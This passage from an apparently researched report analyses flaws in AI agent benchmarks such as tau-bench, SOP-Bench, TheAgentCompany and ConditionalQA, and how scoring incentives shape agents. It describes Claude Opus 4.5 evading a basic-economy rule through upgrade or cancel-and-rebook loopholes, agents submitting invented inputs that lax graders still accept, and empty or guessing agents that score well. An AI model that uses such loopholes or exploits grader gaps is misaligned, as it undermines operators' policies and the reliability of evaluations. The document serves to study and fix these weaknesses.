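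The references for Tasks 2 and 27 follow the lenient reading, but GPT-5 followed the strict one. It withheld the certificate in all four trials of Task 2 and in three of the four trials of Task 27. In one Task 2 trial, it told the customer that compensation was available only with a change or cancellation. In the remaining Task 27 trial, it changed the customer's flights to satisfy the precondition and then issued a certificate for $150. That run also failed, because the reference database still contained the old flights.

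The evidence for a strict reading comes mainly from GPT-5. Not all of the runs behind the 0 out of 12 result on Task 27 followed that reading. Three of Kimi's runs ended after repeated tool errors, and one Mistral run issued a certificate for one passenger instead of three. On Task 2, none of Kimi's four runs reached the question of compensation.

Reviewers disagree about whether these two tasks have a loophole. Cuadron and colleagues call both reference answers plain errors, because they read the clause as allowing a certificate only after a change or cancellation. Sierra's maintainers also removed both certificates when they revised the tasks for τ³. Cao replies that a trained annotator would not have misread a clear clause, so the disagreement is evidence of ambiguity. That argument is weak, because annotators also make mistakes on clear text, such as exchanging an item for itself. The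 strict reading also fits the wording better, because the clause does not cover a customer who does not want to change or cancel.

Under either reading of the clause, the grader is wrong to reject an agent that withholds a certificate. Even the lenient reading permits this, because the clause states that the agent "can" offer one, not that it must.

In Task 5, by contrast, the reference answer is no compensation. The customer flies business class, which meets one of the alternative eligibility conditions, but does not explicitly ask to change or cancel. Cao infers that the annotator reached the right outcome but checked only the customer's membership level. GPT-5 took the same cautious approach to the clause in all three tasks and withheld compensation, passing all four trials of Task 5 and none of the eight trials of the other two.

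### Opposite answers to the same question

In two pairs of tasks, the references reward a workaround, or something close to one, in one task and penalise it in the other.

Tasks 32 and 45 involve basic economy tickets. The policy forbids changing the flights on these tickets but lets every customer "change cabin without changing the flights". An agent could therefore upgrade the ticket to economy and then change its flights under the ordinary rules. The policy does not specify whether the restriction still applies after the upgrade.

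In Task 32, a customer wants a nonstop flight for three passengers and will pay for an upgrade if necessary. The reference answer upgrades the cabin with one tool call and then changes the flight with another. In Task 45, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund and then for a later date, and the reference answer is to refuse both requests. In one trial of Task 45, GPT-5 proposed upgrading the cabin and then changing the flight, did so, and failed. Kimi told the customer in Task 32 that the restriction on flight changes would still apply after an upgrade, but in one trial of Task 45 it offered an upgrade as a way around the restriction.

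The number and order of the calls also affected the scores. On Task 32, three models each had one trial in which they changed the cabin and the flight in a single call. According to Cao, this reached the same final state as the reference, but all three runs scored zero. Changing both at once is harder to defend than making two calls, but Cuadron and colleagues accept a direct change to the nonstop flight as an alternative in τ-Bench Verified.

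Tasks 13 and 29 concern cancelling a reservation and booking a new one. In Task 13, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly to Las Vegas instead of Los Angeles, and in the reference answer the agent transfers the customer to a human. GPT-5 booked a separate reservation in two trials and failed both. In Task 29, a customer wants to replace a round trip between Detroit and LaGuardia with nonstop flights to JFK. GPT-5 declined to modify the reservation, booked a separate one in three of four trials, and scored zero every time. Kimi and Mistral passed five trials between them by modifying the existing reservation.

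Cao classifies Task 29 as a loophole, but it may be an annotation conflict. The policy permits modification "without changing the origin, destination, and trip type", but the reference answer changes the destination airport. The answer complies only if "destination" means the city of New York, not the airport. τ-Bench Verified replaces the modification with a cancellation and a new booking. If the original reference is wrong, the five passing runs broke the policy.

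An agent can also fail one of these tasks through an error unrelated to the loophole. In Task 45, Mistral never mentioned an upgrade. In its three failed trials, it correctly stated a restriction and then violated it, for example by cancelling a reservation it had just found ineligible.

### How much the loopholes change the scores

On average, the models passed 37% of trials on the seven affected tasks and 51% on the other airline tasks. Nearly all of this difference comes from the two compensation tasks, which other reviewers consider plain errors and where tool failures also ended most of Kimi's runs. On the other five affected tasks, the models passed 30 of 60 trials, or 50%.

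Even without those two tasks, GPT-5 did worse on the affected tasks, passing 9 of 20 trials (45%) on the other five compared with 64.5% on unaffected tasks. Kimi and Mistral did slightly better on those five than on the unaffected tasks. Across all seven affected tasks, the gap from unaffected tasks was 32.4 percentage points for GPT-5 and about five each for Kimi and Mistral.

Cao takes this pattern as evidence that the seven tasks are not just hard. If they were, the strongest model, GPT-5, should have the smallest gap between these tasks and the others, but it had the largest. However, the three models performed similarly on these tasks, with GPT-5 passing nine of the 28 trials, Kimi twelve and Mistral ten. GPT-5's gap is larger mainly because it did much better on the other tasks. Three models are also too few to establish that the gap grows with ability.

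Removing the seven tasks raises GPT-5's airline score from 60.0% to 64.5%, while Kimi gains 0.8 points and Mistral 0.7. GPT-5's lead over Kimi grows from 12.5 to 16.2 points, but the order of the three models stays the same. Any model's score rises if an evaluator removes the tasks on which it does badly, so the increase alone does not prove that the tasks are defective, and the evidence for that has to come from the policy text and the runs.

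Cao also measures consistency, using the variance of the four pass/fail results for each model and task. The variance is 0 if all four agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. It averages 0.110 on affected tasks and 0.068 on the others, which is consistent with a model interpreting an ambiguous clause differently from one trial to the next. But a sound task of moderate difficulty would also produce split results, and Task 27 contributes zero variance because every run failed.

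### Why the airline and not the shop?

According to Cao, a loophole affects scores only when the rules are complex and the tools do not enforce them. The shop's policy is also ambiguous, because it allows the tools that modify or exchange items to run "once per order" without specifying whether a failed call counts. But a successful modification moves the order out of "pending" status, and the tools then reject further changes. An agent therefore cannot act on a generous reading of the rule, and the ambiguity does not affect the final database.

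The airline's tools leave more of the checking to the agent. According to the policy, the booking system does not check whether a customer qualifies for cancellation or compensation. The agent can also change a reservation again after each tool call, for example by upgrading it and then modifying it.

| Feature | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional ("if") clauses in the policy | 24 | 13 |
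| Eligibility rules with alternative conditions | 2 | 0 |
| Checks built into the tools | 18 | 32 |
| Statuses that block further action | 1 | 4 |

The mechanism is plausible, but two domains are too few to confirm it. The airline domain has both the more complex policy and the weaker checks, so the comparison does not show how much each contributes. Cao acknowledges this and suggests testing more domains or varying the two factors separately. A direct test would leave the airline policy unchanged and add the missing checks to the tools.

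The classification also depends on judgment. A task counts as affected if a competent human agent could defend the choice that the grader rejected, and people can disagree about that, as they do over Tasks 2 and 27. Cao wrote down decision rules to make the judgments repeatable. The 29 airline tasks that Sierra revised for τ³ include all seven affected tasks. If Sierra had picked the 29 at random, the chance of including all seven would have been 1.6%. This is evidence that the seven tasks had problems, but not that each problem was an ambiguity in the policy.

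Cao's count of affected tasks covers only policy loopholes, so the shop's clean result does not mean that its reference answers are correct. Cuadron and colleagues found many in the shop that were wrong or too narrow.

### Did Claude Opus 4.5 follow the airline policy or evade it?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes two policy loopholes that the model found during τ² airline tests. In one, it treated cancelling and rebooking as separate from modifying, so it cancelled a basic economy reservation and booked the flights the customer wanted. In the other, it upgraded the cabin, changed the flights, and sometimes moved the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards. Anthropic reports that the behaviour appeared without explicit instruction and persisted across several versions of the model during training. The behaviour lowered the model's scores because the reference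 answer was to refuse.

On the favourable reading, the model followed the policy, which forbids changing flights on a basic economy ticket but permits each step of the upgrade route. In its reasoning, the model checked the plan against the rules and concluded, "This would be within policy!" Anthropic's launch announcement, as quoted in the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". The reference answer for Task 32 requires the same route, so the benchmark treats it as correct in at least one case.

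On the unfavourable reading, the model evaded the rule. A ban on changing basic economy flights has little point if any customer can get around it with two extra steps. The system card takes this view in places, describing the upgrade route as a path to an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent" and the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. It also suggests that the model acted out of empathy, since its reasoning included remarks such as "This is heartbreaking" about a customer whose relative had died. Such remarks are weak evidence of a motive, and a kind motive would not make the action compliant.

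Upgrading the ticket to change the flight is easier to defend than cancelling and rebooking, because the customer pays for a more flexible ticket and then uses its flexibility. That defence fails if the agent later moves the customer back to basic economy, since the customer ends up with a changed flight on a ticket that does not allow changes. The cancellation route is doubtful because many basic economy customers may not be entitled to cancel under the policy's four conditions. Cao points out that the conditions could limit either the cancellation or only the refund, and GPT-5 adopted both interpretations in different trials of the same task.

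Anthropic then tested a clearer version of the policy, with wording that explicitly aimed to prevent any path to a modification, direct or indirect, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This shows that the model would respect the rule's purpose once it was stated. It does not settle whether the model should have inferred that purpose from the original text, as an experienced airline employee probably would have.

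Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks and submitted its fixes to the benchmark's developers. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%, close to the cap that Cuadron and colleagues had estimated. On the corrected tasks they scored 87.8% and 77.4%, which widened Opus's lead from 0.1 to 10.4 points. The corrections also fixed other setup and grading problems, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from closing the loopholes. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was correcting a test of its own models. However, it recommends against using the original tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies, and this advice does not favour any model.

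### When the policy grants discretion

A policy can also permit several answers on purpose. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can carry out standard operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that companies write for routine work. A language model generated the procedures, tools and test cases, and human experts reviewed them. The researchers made some procedures harder by making them ambiguous and incomplete, as real company documents often are.

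Xiao and Cai examined a later SOP-Bench procedure for traffic spoofing, in which an agent decides what to do about an account. Each of the 200 cases includes the account's risk level and has one stored decision.

| Risk level | Stored decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| High | Close the account | 92 |
| Medium | Suspend the account | 50 |
| Medium | Issue a warning | 39 |
| Low | Take no action | 19 |

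The policy makes suspension the default for medium risk but lets the investigator issue a warning instead, depending on their assessment. The 39 warnings therefore differ from the default without contradicting the policy. Xiao and Cai do not call them errors or say whether the facts of each case justify a warning. If the facts don't distinguish the warnings from the suspensions, an agent can only guess which decision the annotator chose. An agent that applied the default to every medium-risk case and got the rest right would follow the policy but score 161 out of 200, or 80.5%.

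In the same benchmark, some reference answers for referral abuse cases contradicted the procedure. The earlier rule required the agent to choose the eligible category with the highest score. For one account, "No Violation" scored four points and misleading advertising scored three, so the rule required no action, but the reference answer was to close the account. Xiao and Cai confirmed nine such disagreements among the 200 cases, plus two ties between different actions. The maintainers kept the reference answers and rewrote the rule to give priority to eligible categories that call for closure. All 200 reference answers now match the policy.

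In the traffic-spoofing cases, however, rewriting the rule to specify exactly when to warn and when to suspend would remove the discretion that the current policy gives the investigator. Each case could then have one correct answer, but the benchmark would test whether an agent can apply a fixed rule rather than whether it can make a defensible choice between two permitted actions.

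## Graders that accept empty or incomplete work

A grader can also pass an agent that did nothing or only part of the task. This false acceptance matters for abstention because an agent can pass a task that calls for no change either by reading the rules and correctly refusing or by ignoring the request. A pass therefore doesn't show that the agent knew when to stop.

### An agent that does nothing

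Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran τ-bench with an agent that returns an empty response and stops. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (about 19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). On the airline tasks, it outscored a GPT-4o agent that reads the policy, talks to the customer and uses the tools, which had passed about 35%. On the retail tasks, it scored far below GPT-4o's 61%.

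The airline passes come from tasks that the designers made impossible on purpose. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the reservation and deny the request if the ticket is non-refundable. An empty agent passes as follows:

1. The correct response is a refusal, which changes nothing, so the reference state equals the starting database.
2. The empty agent calls no tools, so its final database also equals the starting database, and r_action = 1.
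3. The task lists no text that the agent's messages must contain, so there is nothing to miss, and r_output = 1.
4. The reward is 1 × 1 = 1.

The empty agent behaves identically in every trial, so its pass^k is 38% for every k. For an agent that succeeds only some of the time, pass^k falls as k rises, so the empty agent compares even better with such agents on pass^k, which measures reliability, than on the ordinary pass rate.

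Zhu and colleagues say the flaw overestimates performance by 38%. That is true of the empty agent, which has no ability, but it doesn't mean other agents' scores are 38 points too high. An agent that talks to the customer can fail these tasks by giving in and cancelling the ticket, so passing still requires some restraint. The experiment does not measure how many ordinary agents passed for bad reasons.

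The weakness that lets a silent customer-service agent pass also lets more plausible failures pass. An agent that refuses without checking the reservation, or invents a rule to justify the refusal, also leaves the database unchanged. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench's grading as capturing both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the right actions, but on the impossible tasks the grading captures neither.

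Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the fault lies in τ-bench's tasks or its grader. In their blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, they treat it as a failure of task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. But in their paper's item-by-item assessment, τ-bench passes all ten task validity checks and fails checks on the grading, two of them because some tasks have an empty reference answer. The second diagnosis is more useful because customers do ask for refunds they cannot have, and a benchmark without such requests could not test whether agents refuse them. The tasks can stay if the grader checks more than the database.

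Correcting reference answers can make this problem worse, as in the earlier example of the refund without a date. An agent that does nothing can now pass tasks where Cuadron and colleagues removed a wrongly required cancellation and the corrected answer contains no other change.

### Telling a reasoned refusal from silence

To give credit for a reasoned refusal of the refund, a grader would need evidence that the agent:

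- looked up the reservation before refusing;
- told the customer that it would not cancel the ticket;
- gave a reason that fits both the reservation and the policy.

The log of tool calls can show that the agent did the lookup. In τ-bench's later banking domain, the grader compares a database that includes such a log, and Xiao and Cai confirmed for one task that a run fails if it omits a required lookup. But a lookup shows only that the agent had the information, not that it used it.

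Searching an agent's messages for required words would catch an agent that says nothing, but not one that outputs all the data. Zhu and colleagues also tested such an agent, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. The extra passes came from tasks whose required text appears word for word in the database.

A person or a judging model has to check the reason, and a judging model can make the same mistake as the database comparison. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted an empty reply on WebArena tasks whose reference answer is "N/A". In another WebArena task, the correct travel time was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an answer of 45 minutes plus 8.

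Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent that pauses should leave a structured record of the unmet condition, the step it took to resolve it, and the result. A grader could compare that record with the reservation and the policy. They cite the 38% result as evidence that benchmarks encourage agents to proceed, but these tasks encourage agents not to proceed. They correctly note that Zhu and colleagues' checklist does not treat abstention as a correct outcome in its own right or measure whether a pause was justified.

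### Missing answers that drop out of the average

Graders also give credit for incomplete work, and the kind of evidence for this differs by benchmark. Xiao and Cai tested the graders of two office-work benchmarks, TheAgentCompany and WorkArena++, with inputs they constructed, so their results show how the graders behave but not how often agents benefit. For ConditionalQA, they used both constructed files and real model responses. Only the SOP-Bench evidence comes from agents carrying out the tasks.

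ConditionalQA's official evaluator ignores questions with no submitted entry because it adds a question to its totals only if an entry exists. It does set the score of each missing entry to zero, but those zeros never count. If a system submits M entries for N questions, and its scores add up to s, the evaluator reports s/M instead of s/N. Counting the missing entries as zero gives

corrected score = original score × M/N

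Xiao and Cai asked three models all 285 development questions, then scored the same responses with the original and the corrected evaluator. Each score is the average exact match with the reference answers, with partial credit on questions that have several answers.

| Model | Missing entries | Questions counted originally | Original score (%) | Corrected score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 285 | 58.63 | 58.63 |
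| GPT6 Luna | 24 | 261 | 52.34 | 47.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 232 | 58.02 | 47.23 |

The correction widens the gap between Gemma and Haiku from 0.6 to 11.4 points and puts Gemma behind Luna. On a second measure, which gives credit for overlapping words, Gemma falls from first place to last.

These questions had no entries because submissions had failed, not because the models had skipped them. Some outputs, for instance, were not valid JSON, the structured format that Xiao and Cai required. A different interface might have produced fewer failures and a smaller correction. Xiao and Cai also rescored eight prediction files from an earlier study, which had entries for all 285 questions, and found no change. The error therefore affects only incomplete submissions, and there is no evidence here that it inflated those earlier results.

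The incentive is still bad, because a system that abstains with an empty list on a question the document answers gets it wrong, while a system that submits nothing for that question loses no credit. A system could even score 100% by answering only a few questions it was sure of, as long as they covered each of the evaluator's categories. A completely empty file produces an error instead of a score, because the program divides by zero when a category has no entries.

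### Decisions that the grader does not check

In one TheAgentCompany task, three departments each have an equipment budget of $10,000. The agent has to collect their requests, find the prices, and tell each manager the total cost and whether the budget covers it. The grader searches each manager's chat for the expected total ($11,917, $5,001 or $18,780) but never checks what the agent said about the budget.

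Xiao and Cai wrote four sets of replies, placed them in the managers' chats and ran the official scoring programs.

| Replies | Points out of 4 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct totals and correct budget judgments | 4 | 1.00 |
| Correct totals, no budget judgments | 4 | 1.00 |
| Correct totals, all three judgments reversed | 4 | 1.00 |
| One total wrong by $1, with judgments as in the first set | 2 | 0.25 |

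The grader deducts three-quarters of the score for a one-dollar error but nothing for telling a manager that $10,000 covers a bill of $18,780. Since no model wrote these replies, the test doesn't show whether agents that find the right totals often misjudge the budget. A capable model would rarely get such a simple comparison wrong, although it might omit it. Xiao and Cai also did not verify the prices behind the expected totals.

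A contributor had already reported a mismatch between this task and its grader. The resulting change told agents to report the total cost, which the grader already checked, but left the grader unchanged. Agents are now less likely to fail for omitting the total, but the grader still doesn't check the budget judgment.

Another TheAgentCompany task asks the agent to correct a file of passwords for five users, two of whom have invalid ones. The grader counts the rows that match a stored username and password and requires exactly five matches. Five copies of one valid row therefore pass, although the file leaves out four users. Xiao and Cai established this from the grader's code and files they constructed, without running an agent. The row check is worth two of the task's four points. For full credit, the agent must also contact the two users with invalid passwords and nobody else.

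The WorkArena++ error comes from a mismatched label. In one class of scheduling tasks, the instructions allow at most one hour between consecutive requests. The grader applies that limit only if the task's goal type is exactly "tight", and otherwise allows 24 hours. This class has the goal type "tight priority", so the grader allows 24 hours.

Xiao and Cai gave the grader a schedule with two requests of the correct length, no overlap and a two-hour gap, and the schedule passed. A two-hour gap failed in a comparable task whose goal type was "tight", which confirms that the stricter check works when the label matches. For the "tight priority" class, the grader still rejected overlapping requests, wrong durations, missing dates and gaps of more than 24 hours.

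An agent therefore benefits only if it leaves a gap of between one and 24 hours and gets everything else right. An agent that keeps to the one-hour limit isn't penalized, because its schedule also meets the looser limit. Xiao and Cai tested only this class and make no claim about the rest of WorkArena++.

### Tool inputs that have no effect

Nandi and colleagues present SOP-Bench as a test of full workflows whose steps depend on one another. In its patient-intake tasks, for example, the agent calls lookup tools, such as one that validates the patient's insurance, and passes the results to a tool called registerPatient. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that the grading does not enforce this dependence. MENTOR is a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a written procedure and blocks those that violate it.

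The registerPatient tool, a mock of a real registration system, ignores its inputs and returns the correct stored result for the patient. The scorer checks the tools' outputs but not the arguments the agent supplied. An agent can therefore look up a patient's insurance, ignore the answer, register the patient with an invented status, and still pass.

Anand and colleagues ran 35 of these tasks five times with each of several models. Without MENTOR's checks, 68% of the Qwen3 runs that SOP-Bench counted as successful, and 48% of the Llama 3.1 runs, included a registration whose inputs did not match the lookup results. When MENTOR blocked mismatched registrations and told the agent what to correct, none of the successful runs contained such a mismatch.

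These figures measure how often agents benefited from a faulty grader, which the constructed tests cannot do. But they cover only one domain and two small models of about eight billion parameters each, so stronger models may make the mistake less often. Anand and colleagues also had an interest in showing that checks on arguments matter, since their system provides such checks, but they left SOP-Bench out of their main results because of the defect.

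The mock tool may also have made the agents' errors more common. A real registration system could reject a wrong insurance status, and the agent could then recheck the lookup result and try again. The mock returns the correct result whatever the agent enters, so the agent gets no sign of the error.

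## Effects on scores, rankings and training

A few conflicted tasks can change which of two agents ranks first. In a constructed example, a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 8 are total conflicts, so an agent that follows their instructions fails them. Agent A solves 80% of the 92 sound tasks and follows the instructions on the other 8. Agent B solves only 76% of the sound tasks but guesses the outcome the grader expects on half of the conflicted ones. Agent B therefore ranks first, with an overall score of 73.9% to Agent A's 73.6%.

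| Agent | Points from sound tasks | Points from conflicted tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 × 92 = 73.6 | 0 | 73.6 |
| B | 0.76 × 92 = 69.9 | 0.50 × 8 = 4 | 73.9 |

B ranks first even though it is worse than A at the sound tasks and broke its instructions four times. A could not have scored more than 92, however capable it was.

In general, let c be the share of tasks that are total conflicts, a the agent's pass rate on the sound tasks, and g the share of conflicted tasks on which it produces the accepted outcome. Then

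score = (1 − c)a + cg

An obedient agent has g = 0, so its ceiling is 1 − c. A worse agent B overtakes a better agent A when

a_A − a_B < (g_B − g_A) × c/(1 − c)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.08/0.92, or about 0.043. B can therefore be up to 4.3 percentage points worse on the sound tasks and still come first. If B guessed the expected outcome every time, it could be 8.7 points worse.

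The gap between 73.6 and 73.9 is small compared with the standard error of a single run over 100 tasks, which is about four points. Evaluators usually reduce random error by adding trials, but here more trials would only make them more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Why guessing pays

Guessing can also raise scores on tasks whose reference answers are correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for graders that give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model believes its best answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p and abstaining scores 0. Some answer must be correct, so p is above zero and guessing always has the higher expected score.

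Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". One of them, SWE-bench, scores a wrong patch and an admission of uncertainty the same. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. The proof doesn't apply to tasks where abstaining can be the accepted outcome, such as WebArena's "N/A" tasks.

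In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured how far this can distort a comparison. They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |

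o4-mini ranked above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and moved ahead, with 21.8% correct against o4-mini's 20.2%. It therefore scored lower in the first test because it abstained more, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly. Most of the researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, but both models are the company's own.

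### The confidence threshold

An evaluator can remove the incentive to guess by charging for errors. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L, then answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60% confidence, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds, while the 2026 paper gives the penalty as 3.

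Giving partial credit for abstention has the same effect as penalizing errors. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model can act on it. They call this an open rubric. The instructions and the grading then favour abstaining at the same level of confidence. To test whether open rubrics change what developers would adopt, they tried a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed.

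On ordinary accuracy, with no stated rubric, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four scores, and Gemini's average rose from 0.46 to 0.55. The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

However, stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. The threshold rule specifies how confident a model should be before it answers, but the model still has to estimate its confidence correctly.

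### When the error is an irreversible action

An agent's wrong action may be impossible to undo, whereas a user can ignore a wrong answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite deleting a record, sending a message and making a payment, and add that an early mistake of this kind limits what the agent can do later to correct it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad. A single threshold is therefore hard to justify for a benchmark that mixes actions with very different consequences.

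The same calculation works if the penalty reflects the harm. Suppose that a correct action is worth b, a wrong one does harm h, and stopping is worth 0. Acting pays when

p > h/(b + h)

If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold is 0.75, as before. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.99, and an agent that is 90% sure should not act. If the agent can easily reverse an action, h is small and much lower confidence is enough.

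An agent can often also check before it acts. In a constructed case with b = 1, h = 99 and p = 0.9, acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 99 = −9 on average, and stopping is worth 0. Suppose a database lookup shows whether the action is right but reduces the value by 0.1. Checking first and acting only if the action is right is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, which makes it the best of the three options.

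Uncertainty also builds up over a task, because later steps depend on earlier assumptions. If an agent makes five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. The agent would meet a 75% threshold at each step but not for the whole task.

### What rescoring changed

Xiao and Cai rescored unchanged responses to two sets of tax questions, as they had for ConditionalQA. Each of the same three models gave one response per question. The models had no tools, so the results concern written answers, not agents' actions.

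| Model | RuleArena Tax, original (of 300) | RuleArena Tax, corrected | LegalBench SARA, original (of 96) | LegalBench SARA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 8 | 91 |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 9 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 8 | 88 |

The program that produced the reference answers for RuleArena Tax omitted a rule printed on the tax form. Line 22 is the result of a subtraction, with the instruction "If zero or less, enter -0-". In one case, the program calculated 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090 and carried the negative number forward, which produced a refund of $387. A taxpayer who followed the form would owe $703, but a response of $703 was marked wrong.

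Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, so no model's score could change by more than nine percentage points. All three models gained and their order stayed the same, but Haiku's lead over Gemma fell from 14 accepted answers to 4. The lead shrank because Gemma got 25 of the 27 affected questions right, compared with 20 for Luna and 16 for Haiku, but had earned nothing for those questions under the original references.

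This distortion can arise without any model guessing the wrong reference answers. Only one response, from Haiku, matched any of the 27 wrong references, and it reached the same amount by coincidence through a different calculation. In the formula above, g was close to zero for every model. The conflict lowered the score most for the model that was best at the affected questions.

The LegalBench fault was in the grader. These questions come from SARA, the tax dataset introduced earlier, and ask for an amount of tax, with a tolerance of about 10%. The grader deleted every decimal point before reading the amount, so it read "$259,487.13" as 25,948,713 and rejected it, although the reference answer was $259,487. In effect, a response had to leave out the cents to pass, but the prompt didn't ask for that.

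Keeping the decimal point raised the number of accepted answers to between 83 and 87. The grader also rejected responses of exactly zero on four questions whose correct answer is zero, because it added 0.1 to the reference answer, divided the response by the sum, and required a result within 0.1 of 1. Correcting this gave each model four more accepted answers.

The original scores of 8% or 9% would have suggested that the models could hardly calculate tax, but the corrected scores are above 90%. Luna originally ranked first, with Haiku and Gemma tied behind it, but after the correction Haiku was first and Luna last. This change shows that the original ranking was meaningless, but it is weak evidence about the models themselves, because Luna had led by only one answer and the corrected scores span only four answers.

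### Original and cleaned airline tasks

Princeton publishes two leaderboards for τ-bench's airline domain, each listing 13 agents. *τ-bench (airline, original)* covers all 50 tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers only the 26 without known defects.

| Pass rate | Original, 50 tasks (%) | Cleaned, 26 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 58.8 | 83.1 |
| Median | 47.2 | 65.4 |
| Lowest | 21.3 | 32.1 |

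The gap between the highest and lowest scores is also wider on the cleaned tasks, at 51 points compared with 37.5, because the defective tasks had held some scores down. By comparison, leaving out only the seven loophole tasks that Cao identified in τ² raised GPT-5's airline score by 4.5 points.

The average pass rate is 44.4% on the original set and 62.0% on the cleaned set, which excludes 24 tasks. If both leaderboards cover the same agents, they passed only about a quarter of the excluded tasks. This is consistent with wrong reference answers causing correct runs to fail, but the excluded tasks may also have been harder. Separating the two effects would require rescoring the runs on those tasks against corrected reference answers.

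### Reference answers that models learn from

If a benchmark includes a wrong reference answer in a model's input, the error can also change what the model does. OpenExempt, a legal benchmark about the property that debtors can protect from creditors, supplies reference answers from earlier steps to help with later ones. For some assets, the program that generates these answers applies an exemption only once, although the benchmark's annotations allow it more than once.

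Xiao and Cai adapted 69 of its cases and asked each model for the total value left unprotected. Haiku got 50 right with the original intermediate amounts, 68 with corrected amounts, and all 69 with no intermediate amounts. In one case, a married couple could protect $8,900 of a car's value, but the original amount supplied was $4,450. Haiku used that figure and reported $19,690 unprotected instead of $15,240. Correcting the amounts changed the other two models' scores much less, raising Luna's from 66 to 68 and lowering Gemma's from 65 to 64.

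Some benchmarks also publish reference solutions for use in training. DeonticBench, which tests reasoning over rules, includes a program for a tax case in which Alice supports her father. The program counts the father twice and leaves out Alice, but still reaches the correct exemption of $4,000. Training on this program would expose a model to a wrong method paired with a right answer. Xiao and Cai did not train a model on it, so it is unknown whether such training does harm.

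### Does rewarding completion teach agents to proceed?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earned more reward. If developers use a benchmark-style grader to supply the reward, and its criteria conflict with a task's instructions, training can teach the model to meet the criteria instead of following the instructions.

In the example of the refund without a date, suppose an agent attempts the task eight times. It stops as instructed in seven attempts, then guesses and issues the refund in the eighth. The eighth attempt earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average is 1/8. A training method that compares each attempt's reward with the average will make guessing more likely and stopping less likely. If the agent had stopped all eight times, the rewards would have been equal and it would have learned nothing from the comparison, so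 the problem begins only once the agent sometimes guesses.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue more broadly that the whole process of building agents favours proceeding without the necessary information or permission, a tendency they call compliance bias. They say it begins when human raters prefer confident responses that complete the task, because training then rewards those qualities. Benchmarks add to it by giving a correct guess full credit. Companies reinforce it when they judge products by completion rates and by how few turns a conversation takes, since an agent that asks more questions looks worse on both.

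Parts of this argument have direct evidence. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite work by Sharma and colleagues showing that models trained on human feedback adapt their answers to what users seem to want, even when that makes the answers wrong. The benchmarks' scoring rules are public. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also tested seven models on their own set of 120 tasks in which an agent should pause, and the models failed to pause between 20% and 49% of the time.

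The link from training to these failures is an inference, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian did not train a model or compare one before and after training. The prompt's call for efficiency could also explain some of the failures, since the share of these tasks on which GPT-4o paused rose from 53% to 83% when the prompt advised against guessing.

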